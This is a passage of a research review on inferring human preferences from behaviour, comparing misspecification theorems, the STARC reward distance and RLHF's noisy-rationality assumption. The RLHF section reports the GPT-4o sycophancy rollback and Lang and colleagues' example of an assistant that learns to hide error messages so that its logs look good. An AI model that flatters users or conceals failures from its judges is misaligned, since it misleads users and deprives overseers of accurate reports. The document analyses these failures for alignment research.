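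This view also still requires a model of behaviour. When the people affected have not reached an agreement, the paper would sometimes have the system follow the norms they would agree to. To predict those norms, the system needs a model of how people's interests and errors shape what they accept. A good assistant also has to learn what its user wants. The paper recommends models based on resource rationality for this and suggests they may avoid the impossibility theorem, though they would still need independent evidence of how much time and effort thinking takes.

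Learning norms from behaviour has already proved difficult. *Reading the Room* (2026) proposes aligning AI with the norms that a community adopts and enforces, but finds that language models tend to imitate behaviour that isn't a norm. Children do this too, but they copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, and the models showed no such restraint. The problem resembles separating preferences from errors. Passengers who push onto a train before others have got off may be following a local custom or breaking one, and counting them won't show which.

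Defenders of standards can answer that people can write a standard down, argue about it and revise it, and that they can agree on a rule without agreeing on how to rank every outcome. If an assistant's rule is to bring whatever the woman orders at the counter, she can read the rule and object to it, whereas she would have trouble finding a mistaken weight in a reward function. But the assistant will keep bringing her doughnuts four days in five until she objects.

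## How much a small error in the behavioural model changes the inferred preferences

Hong and colleagues argue that a slightly wrong model of human behaviour leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about what people want. If so, each advance in psychology will make inferred preferences more accurate. Skalse and Abate argue that a tiny flaw can ruin the conclusions, in which case better models may be little use until they are almost perfect. Both positions are supported by proofs.

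### Best actions and full rankings

In their first paper on the question, Skalse and Abate set aside the problem of limited data. The learner sees the teacher's whole policy and looks for a reward function that would produce it. Let f be the learner's behavioural model, g the teacher's real way of deciding, and R* the true reward function. The learner ends up with some reward function R̂ for which

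f(R̂) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if every such R̂ is good enough, whatever the true reward function R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of "good enough". The lenient one requires R̂ and R* to have the same optimal policies, while the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose a man eats in the same canteen every day, and soup is worth 2 to him, pasta 1 and curry 0. The learner assumes noisy optimality with β = 1. The table shows what the learner would infer from different habits.

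| How often he takes soup, pasta and curry | Inferred worth of each | Best dish correct | Full ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 4, 2, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | Yes | No |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.51, −0.41, 0 | Yes | No |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.41, 0.92, 0 | No | No |

In the third row the dishes are in the right order, but the ranking of policies is still wrong because a policy can mix dishes. Eating pasta every day is worth as much to him as alternating between soup and curry. The learner assigns a value of 1.10 a day to eating pasta and 0.90 to alternating, so it would recommend pasta.

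Skalse and Abate prove that assuming noisy optimality leads to the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the teacher takes the optimal actions more often than any others. (As technical conditions, the teacher must also sometimes take every action and must take all optimal actions equally often.) Many real errors meet this standard, but those of the woman who takes the doughnut four days in five do not.

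The full ranking is much harder to recover. A learner that assumes noisy optimality recovers it only if the teacher is also noisily optimal, so that the learner is wrong only about the value of β. The second row of the table shows such a case, with a true β of 2. The teacher's β may depend on what they want, but it has to be the same in every situation. A commuter who chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening violates this condition, even if she takes the best train most of the time. Likewise, a learner that assumes maximum causal entropy recovers the ranking only if it is wrong only about the weight α on randomness.

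A learner that assumes strict optimality takes the observed actions to be exactly the optimal ones. Any error in that assumption therefore makes its conclusion about the optimal policies wrong.

In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate explain why most behavioural models probably tolerate a wrong β. Suppose small changes in reward change behaviour only slightly, but multiplying all the rewards by a positive number makes no difference. Behaviour would then stay the same as the rewards shrank towards zero, so everyone would act as if they wanted nothing. Any sensible smooth model must therefore respond to the scale of the rewards. The model can tolerate a mistake about scale because it doesn't affect the ranking.

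These theorems assume unlimited data, so they are compatible with the simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, in which a wrong β made inferences noticeably worse when learners had seen only a few choices.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong odds

A behavioural model also includes assumptions about how the teacher discounts the future and what results they expect from their actions. Suppose a teacher with a discount factor of 0.5 is indifferent between 1 point now and a prize two steps later. The prize must be worth 4 points, because 0.5² × 4 = 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves 0.9² × x = 1 and concludes that the prize is worth about 1.23 points.

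If the machine also plans with a discount factor of 0.9, its errors about the discount factor and the prize's value cancel out for this choice, and it is as indifferent as the teacher. With a different delay, the errors no longer cancel out. Offered 1.5 points now or the prize one step later, the teacher would wait, since the prize is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points now. The machine would take the 1.5 points, since it values the prize at 0.9 × 1.23 = 1.11. If the teacher regards their own impatience as a mistake and would rather discount by 0.9, the machine is wrong about the original choice too, because the prize two steps away is then worth 3.24 points now instead of 1.

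Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong, none of the three standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies. The result covers every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which should include most models with exponential discounting. A similar theorem covers mistakes about the environment, such as a wrong estimate of the chance of missing a connection. They found the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a teacher used.

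Their proof concerned exact agreement between optimal policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct optimal policies, and left the question for later work. In the example of the prize, a small error in the discount factor does have a small effect. If the teacher's factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91, the learner infers that the prize is worth 1.21 instead of 1.23. The error grows with the delay. For a prize 50 steps away, the learner would infer 112 instead of 194.

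### An upper limit on the error

Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by a list of numbers θ, which might be the weights a commuter gives to minutes and changes. They measure the error in the inference by the squared distance between the inferred list and the true one, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². To measure the error in the behavioural model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability p(a) that the teacher takes each action with the probability m(a) that the model gives it:

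D = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / m(a) )

D is zero if the model is exactly right. If a teacher takes the better of two options 60% of the time and the model predicts 73%, D is 0.04.

For any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of observations and any model, there is a teacher whom the model describes almost perfectly but whose reward parameters the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in those parameters is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this teacher by taking the model and raising the probability of tiny intervals around the actions that the learner observed.

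Hong and colleagues give an example in which an action is any number from 0 to 1, and a parameter sets whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The learner sees the teacher choose the number 1 once and infers that the teacher likes high numbers. In fact the teacher likes low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the teacher would hardly ever choose a number inside it, so the learner's model of the teacher remains accurate overall. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the example is adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

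Their main theorem excludes teachers like this one by assuming strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the graph must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected error then has an upper limit proportional to the divergence, averaged over the situations the teacher encounters:

E[ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · D

With unlimited data, the argument is roughly as follows. The learner chooses the parameters that make the teacher's behaviour most likely under its model. At the true parameters, the model's average log-probability for the teacher's actions is D below the best possible, so no other parameters can fit better by more than D. Strong log-concavity means that the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters. The squared distance between the true and best-fitting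 parameters is therefore at most 2D/c.

The limit is more useful when c is larger. The careless teacher prefers salad by 1 but takes it only 60% of the time, so with β = 1 the learner puts her preference at 0.41, an error of 0.59. If the learner considers only preferences of up to 2 in either direction, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.88, which is informative. If it considers preferences of up to 5, c falls to 0.007 and the limit rises to 3.5, which is almost useless. People with very strong preferences behave nearly alike, so it is hard to infer from their behaviour exactly how strong those preferences are.

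Strong log-concavity can also fail to hold at all. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also work out what the theorem implies for a wrong discount factor. If the teacher discounts by γ* and the learner assumes γ̂, then

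D ≤ 2 · |A| · Rmax · |γ̂ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*) )

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax the largest possible reward. The divergence therefore vanishes as the two factors approach each other. But the formula is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 8.9, which is about 220 times the divergence in the 60% example.

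### Tests on grids and in a landing game

Hong and colleagues then checked whether errors stay small in practice. They began with three small grids, each with a goal, some lava and a waypoint. An agent could stop at the waypoint for a reward of 1 or take a longer and more dangerous route to the goal. The goal's reward was the number to be inferred. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated teachers underestimated this risk, so they headed for the goal too readily. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint.

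The learner always assumed that the teachers were noisily optimal. As the teachers' biases grew, so did the error in the inferred reward, but less than proportionally to the divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour. The same bias caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, and the divergence was also larger in that grid. The divergence therefore predicted the error better than the size of the bias did.

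Harder tests used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The results again followed the pattern the theorem predicts.

For the last test, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate the ten people's combined games, and used it as the teacher. They gave the learner a series of models of the teacher that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation in different proportions. The more of the imitation a model contained, the more accurately the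 learner located the pad. The results showed no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inference.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The ten players came from the researchers' laboratory and the wider Berkeley group, and the learner had only one number to infer. The players were also pursuing an assigned goal, so the test shows how well a learner can infer what people are trying to do, not what they want. And because each model in the series blended optimal play with the correct model, every step brought it closer to the truth. Improving a real model may correct one error but leave another that it used to offset, which could make the inference worse.

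### How far apart two reward functions are

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that Hong and colleagues leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined and don't establish whether it normally holds. They also object to the assumption that one reward function fits the data best, since usually many fit equally well. Hong and colleagues call this assumption "rather strong", but treat ambiguity as a separate problem from errors in the model.

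The third objection is that the distance measure doesn't show whether two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If changing trains is better by 0.01 under one and worse by 0.01 under the other, the two are almost the same numerically, but a machine would change trains under the first and not under the second. If changing trains is better by 1 under one and by 100 under the other, the two are far apart, but the machine would change trains under both.

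Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which they had developed with others. It compares two reward functions in a given environment and with a given discount factor:

1. Remove everything that makes no difference to behaviour. Of all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping, or by shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, take the smallest, c(R).
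2. Divide it by its length, so that its scale no longer matters: s(R) = c(R) / ‖c(R)‖.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results: d = ½ · ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In between, it equals the sine of half the angle between the two standardised functions. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula that distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal functions are 0.71 apart.

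The table compares the two measures for the man in the canteen. For the ordinary distance, each set of inferred values is first shifted so that its average is zero.

| How often he takes soup, pasta and curry | Ordinary distance from the truth | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 1.41 | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 1.27 | 0.53 |

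The ordinary distance is largest in the top row, where the learner has the ranking exactly right and is wrong only about β. The STARC distance in that row is zero.

One theoretical argument for STARC is that it bounds regret. When a machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high as its current one under the inferred reward function, the true value it can lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. The worst-case loss is also at least another constant times that distance, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Hong and colleagues had suggested a different measure, EPIC, for future work, but Skalse and Abate reject it because shifting reward among an action's outcomes can change it almost arbitrarily.

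However, STARC does not account for how much a preference matters. Someone who prefers one route by 0.01 loses only 0.01 if a machine chooses the other, yet STARC treats this as the largest possible error. The ordinary distance treats it as trivial, which seems more reasonable if the numbers have a fixed meaning. They do when β is known, because a gap of 0.01 then means the person is almost equally likely to take either route. STARC is more suitable if the machine will use the reward function only to choose the best policy and its designer cares about what share of the achievable value the machine loses.

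### Why a tiny mistake can have a large effect

Skalse and Abate use this measure to study how large the error in the inferred preferences can be when the teacher's behaviour differs only slightly from what the model predicts. They prove that no continuous behavioural model, including noisy optimality and maximum causal entropy, can guarantee a distance below the maximum of 1, however small the difference in behaviour.

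A small error in the behavioural model can change the inferred preferences a lot because people with weak preferences behave almost alike, even when those preferences are opposite. With β = 1, someone who prefers the left-hand route by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the right-hand route by 0.01 takes the left one 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point would make one person's behaviour match the other's, although their reward functions are a STARC distance of 1 apart.

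In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely, and that it would be natural to exclude them. In the shorter paper they argue that requiring a minimum size would not help, but their argument concerns size before standardisation, and potential shaping can make up nearly all of that without affecting behaviour. In a finite environment, setting both a minimum and a maximum size after standardisation solves the problem, so that sufficiently small changes in behaviour cause only small errors. For example, if the walker's preference is at least 0.5, they take the better route at least 62% of the time, and their behaviour would have to change by more than 12 percentage points to suggest the opposite preference.

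The negative results about discounting and the environment are harder to avoid. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. A nearly correct factor therefore does not guarantee nearly correct results, although they had earlier presumed that it would.

Suppose a traveller gets 900 points for arriving at a junction and loses 1,000 points one step later, on leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.90 these cancel, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so a teacher who discounts by 0.90 behaves the same with these points as without them. With a factor of 0.91, going through the junction loses the traveller 10 points, which is easily enough to change which route is best.

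A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it infers the same reward function in both. That function can't be close to both of the true ones, because they are far apart under the learner's discount factor. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't help, because the bonus and the penalty can always be made large enough to produce the same effect. The 0.5 in the theorem arises because the two true reward functions are nearly 1 apart, so the inferred one must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

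A mistake about probabilities has a similar effect. The commuter catches her connection 80% of the time. If she gets an extra 1,000 points whenever she catches it and loses 4,000 whenever she misses it, her average reward stays the same. But if the learner believes that she catches it 79% of the time, the same changes appear to reduce her average reward by 50 points a journey.

Skalse and Abate also give an example that looks less contrived. An agent moves around a slippery grid, where an attempt to step right is equally likely to carry it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for any movement to the right. Another takes away 1 point for moving straight right but gives 2 points for moving diagonally right. Under both, a move to the left earns the negative of the matching move to the right. An attempt to go right earns 1 point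 on average under either function, so the teacher acts the same. A learner that thinks the grid isn't slippery would expect only straight moves, for which the two functions give exactly opposite rewards.

All these proofs concern the worst case. A model fails the test if it does badly on a single pair of reward functions, even if it would do well on nearly all the others. A reward function that gives a commuter 900 points for arriving at a junction and takes away 1,000 for leaving it is implausible, and a learner that started with a preference for simple or modest reward functions would not infer it. Skalse and Abate point out that some restrictions remove the difficulty completely. For example, if only one step in the task can bring any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

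Restricting which reward functions are allowed may make the inferred preferences less sensitive to small errors in the behavioural model, but the true reward function has to satisfy the restrictions too. A designer who allows only simple reward functions will misread anyone whose preferences are complicated.

### Where the two sides disagree

The theorems are compatible because they cover different cases. Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires a single best-fitting set of parameters, with the fit getting steadily worse in every direction away from it. If the learner considers every possible reward function, potential shaping always provides a direction in which the fit doesn't change, so c is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Skalse and Abate's results about discounting rely on these directions. In *Lunar Lander* there were no such directions, because the learner had to find only the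 position of the pad.

The two sides also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both prove that a very small change in behaviour can cause a very large error, though one proof relies on unrepresentative observations and the other on very weak preferences. Both also accept that a learner can't guarantee good results in every new environment. Hong and colleagues compare the parameters directly for this reason. An adversarial environment could magnify any small disagreement between two reward functions, so they can't limit how badly a machine might perform without knowing where it will act. Skalse and Abate's measure avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance.

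Hong and colleagues are more optimistic than Skalse and Abate about what to expect in practice. They conclude that better models of people will lead to more accurate rewards and are worth the effort to build. Skalse and Abate conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour is "highly sensitive" to errors in the model, and that reliable results in the real world may be too difficult to guarantee. They recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other sources of evidence, and designing algorithms that allow for a wrong model.

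Each conclusion goes further than the proofs. Hong and colleagues say that, under their assumptions, refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but they prove only that an upper limit on the error falls. The error can rise while the limit falls, and Milli and Dragan had already shown that a model can predict people better and still infer their rewards worse. Skalse and Abate show that, without further assumptions, a small error in the model can't be guaranteed to cause only a small error in the inferred reward, but not that large errors are common. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a roughly correct model of the teacher's bias was often enough.

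Which result is more relevant depends on how much the designer already knows. If a system has to estimate only how many minutes a commuter would give up to avoid a change, and her journeys involve real trade-offs between the two, the case is close to the one Hong and colleagues studied, and a small error about her discount factor will do little harm. A large neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to the case Skalse and Abate studied. Many settings of the network's parameters represent the same reward function, so no single setting fits best, and only the way the network is trained keeps it from ending up with a strange one.

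Neither result is very informative about large errors. When the model predicts that a woman will take the doughnut 27% of the time and she takes it 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.61. Even if the learner considers only preferences of up to 2, Hong and colleagues' limit allows an error of 3.4 in the inferred preference, more than enough to reverse her preference for salad.

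## How well the assumption holds when people compare AI answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, including the best-known chatbots, on people's judgements of their outputs. These people are the teachers, and the usual method assumes that their judgements are noisily optimal.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A simple form of the method has three steps:

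1. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question, and a judge picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that explains the judges' choices.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score highly.

The second step uses the noisy-optimality formula for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

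Training looks for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely, and treats any choice of the lower-scoring answer as random error.

Comparisons avoid some problems with demonstrations, such as having to guess which options the teacher considered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem that if judges see everything the system did and follow the formula exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of action, up to an added constant. That is enough to find the best policy.

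If the judges don't follow the formula, the third step can make matters worse. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. With β at 1, the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.41 higher, and a language model that only maximises the score will flatter every time.

### Errors that many judges share

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* illustrates the problem with a well-known psychology question. Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A chatbot trained on their judgements would learn to give the wrong answer.

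Checking how often judges agree would not expose such an error. Two judges picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) whether 80% of judges choose the right answer or 80% choose the wrong one. Agreement rates measure only how random the judgements are, so they could even rise if most judges were drawn to long answers or a confident tone regardless of quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

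On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

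The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

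The episode shows that users in a short trial can approve of a product with a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it within days. It is weaker evidence that their ratings caused the fault. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account describes no experiment that separates the causes. Users also rated single answers, so the episode doesn't directly test the formula for comparisons.

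It also doesn't show that the users who liked the update were mistaken, since some people may enjoy flattery. OpenAI judged the behaviour against its Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving it more weight is a normative assumption, like trusting the evening orders of the woman at the lunch counter over her lunchtime choices.

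### Judges who see only part of the work

A judge with no biases can still reward the wrong behaviour if they see only part of it. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the judge reads only a log of the results.

Installing the first program earns 1 point. The assistant can then stop, or try to install a second program, which works half the time. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure loses one more point, for a total of −5. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the first program or hid a failure. The judge therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

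| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward as it appears to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the second program and reports any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the first program | 1 | −2 |

Hiding errors looks best because a reported failure is worth −4 and a silent log appears to be worth −2. The judge already suspects the assistant, but honesty would look better only if the judge thought that more than five in six silent logs hid a failure.

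A judge can also be too suspicious. Suppose the second program works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the first. A judge who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values a silent log at −4.4. Trying the second program and reporting the result is worth −2.5 on average, so to avoid looking dishonest, the assistant learns to make attempts that usually fail.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever a policy that looks best to the judge isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same log. The judges in this theory are noisily optimal, given what they believe:

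P(log o preferred to log o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

G is the total reward, and the averages use the judge's beliefs about what happened. The standard method mistakenly treats these averages as the true rewards.

The obvious fix is to include the judge's beliefs in the model. In four tests with a simulated judge, the standard method never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the judge's beliefs exactly found it in three. In the fourth, this learner still learned to hide errors. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, so the comparisons can't show that the judge prefers them left on. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons were ambiguous there too.

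Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no such ambiguity, sufficiently small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But it is hard to find out what real judges believe about work they haven't seen. Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which training on judgements made with limited information or limited time produced deceptive behaviour.

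### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

Judges may also answer a different question from the one the model assumes. When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual model assumes they judge each clip by the total reward earned in it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

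In their example, every step costs 1 point until an agent reaches its goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips add up to −2, so the usual model expects judges to be indifferent. But the agent in the second clip is now four steps further from the goal than the agent in the first. Its regret, the value it has lost by not acting optimally, is 4, while the first agent's is zero. In general,

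regret(clip) = Σₜ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) )

where V(s) is the value of the best action in state s. Knox and colleagues then replace the difference in reward with the difference in regret:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1))))

This model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first clip. A learner that assumes the judges add up rewards would conclude that the two steps in the first clip earned 4 points more than the two in the second. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. The confusion could be harmless as long as the goal does not move, because the best step always gets the highest score. If the goal moved, the scores would still lead the agent to the old location.

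Even if judges add up rewards, comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether each step loses 1 point or earns 1 point, because the difference between the two clips' totals is the same either way. An agent that learned that every step earns a point would avoid the goal to keep collecting points.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and asked them to compare clips of a van driving around a grid. Excluding people who hadn't understood the game left 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average prediction error (log loss) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for a coin toss, which is roughly like giving each actual answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50% respectively. The regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual judgements well, partly because people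 could also answer that two clips were equally good.

The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the usual model when the sets of judgements were small, and both models always did when the sets were larger. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the usual model. Without those comparisons, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

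The distinction matters less for ordinary chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues show that the two models are identical when both clips start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance, which is roughly true of two complete answers to the same question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also points out that the main method for training language models on comparisons follows from either model. The paper explores a different remedy, influencing judges so that their answers fit the model.

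Whether people judge outcomes or decisions could matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Suppose one agent deletes old files without a backup and happens to lose nothing important, while another spends a minute making a backup first. A judge who looks only at the outcome may prefer the first agent because it was faster, while one who looks at the decision will prefer the second because it was careful. Inferring a judge's preferences correctly therefore requires knowing which of the two they assessed.

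### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

If some judgements are less reliable than others, a learner could use a different β for each comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026, tests this idea. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the judge's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

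β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

In the main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch. A choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002.

The experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 kinds of bias. Each question had an unbiased answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated the judges by labelling the biased answer as better three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a small language model, and tested the result on 2,900 new questions.

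| Training | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β fixed, or chosen at random | about 1.7% |
| β lowered for suspected bias | 67.6% |

The middle row shows how training can amplify an error. A quarter of the labels favoured the unbiased answer, but the trained model almost never gave it.

The method's benefit depended on how accurate the bias detector was. For the 21 kinds of bias that the detector recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. To improve the detector, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds it usually got wrong, and reversed its classifications for those.

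### Whether a lower β corrects a bias

As at the lunch counter, lowering β cannot by itself correct a bias. During training, each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's with a force of

β / (1 + exp(β · gap))

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. This is positive for every positive β. Lowering β towards zero eventually weakens the push, but it never reverses it.

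Suppose four judges answer the question about Linda, and three choose the wrong answer. If β is 1 for all four, the wrong answer scores 1.10 higher than the right one, and lowering β equally for all four widens the gap. But if β is 0.1 for the three wrong choices and stays at 1 for the right one, the right answer scores 1.64 higher. The right answer scores higher whenever β for the wrong choices is below a third.

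The correction therefore depends on one judge having been right and on knowing which one. If all four had chosen the wrong answer, the learner would also prefer it, or learn nothing if β were zero. The size of the corrected gap also means little, because it depends on how far the designer lowers β.

A second experiment supports this explanation. It used a smaller set of questions, 21 of them for testing. A model trained with a fixed β gave the right answer 9.9% of the time. Lowering β based on which answer the judge chose raised this to 54.6%, but lowering it based on the question alone gave 9.4%.

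This method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence than as a model of how people choose, and β no longer really measures the judge's rationality. Suppose the right answer is better by 1, and β is 1 if the judge chooses it and 0.1 if the judge chooses the other. The formula then gives these two choices probabilities of 73% and 48%, which add up to more than 100%.

In the lunch counter example, the designer of a bias detector would still have to decide whether choosing the doughnuts or choosing the evening salads was the mistake.

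### Choosing what to ask

Judges also make mistakes because they can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) addresses this with robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people.

The robot sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly, and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the rest have almost no effect on the reward. It then picks the comparisons that should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most, which tend to be about the poorly taught features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

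In simulations, choosing questions this way raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method that also chose informative questions but trusted all the demonstrations equally. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of a task. In a study with twelve people, better questions and instructions about what to focus on each improved what the robot learned, and combining them worked best. The robot already knew which features were poorly taught, so the study didn't test how well it could find them.

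The instructions have a drawback, because a judge who thinks only about the distance to people doesn't show how to weigh it against the distance to the laptop. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Some participants also said they wanted to balance the features themselves.

A similar approach might help with AI answers, for instance by asking judges to check only the facts in two answers that differ mainly in accuracy. Merker and colleagues did not test this. It would help most when judges had overlooked an error, and less when they couldn't recognise one or knowingly preferred to be flattered.

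### Which view this evidence favours

The evidence favours including judges' known errors in the model of how they choose. A learner that treats every error as random noise can't correct for a mistake that most judges share, and if judges can't detect hidden failures, it will teach an assistant to hide them. The learners that did better modelled what the judge could see or had a way to recognise biased choices.

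This information came from outside the comparisons, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Lang and colleagues gave their learner the judge's beliefs. The bias detector used labelled examples and what a language model had already learned about human error. Such information is easier to find for many chatbot questions than for choices of lunch. Hardly anyone who understands the question about Linda would defend the popular answer, so a developer can call it a mistake without much controversy. Questions with checkable answers also provide the known rewards that a learner needs to estimate people's errors from data. Flattery is harder to handle, and OpenAI relied on a written standard for it, much as the critics of preference-based alignment recommend.

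The support is still modest. The tests of hidden failures and of changing β used simulated judges, and the tests with real people had them judge delivery vans and robot arms. These repairs have yet to be tested with real people judging AI answers. The assumption of random error may also be good enough for short answers that judges can read in full and check for themselves.
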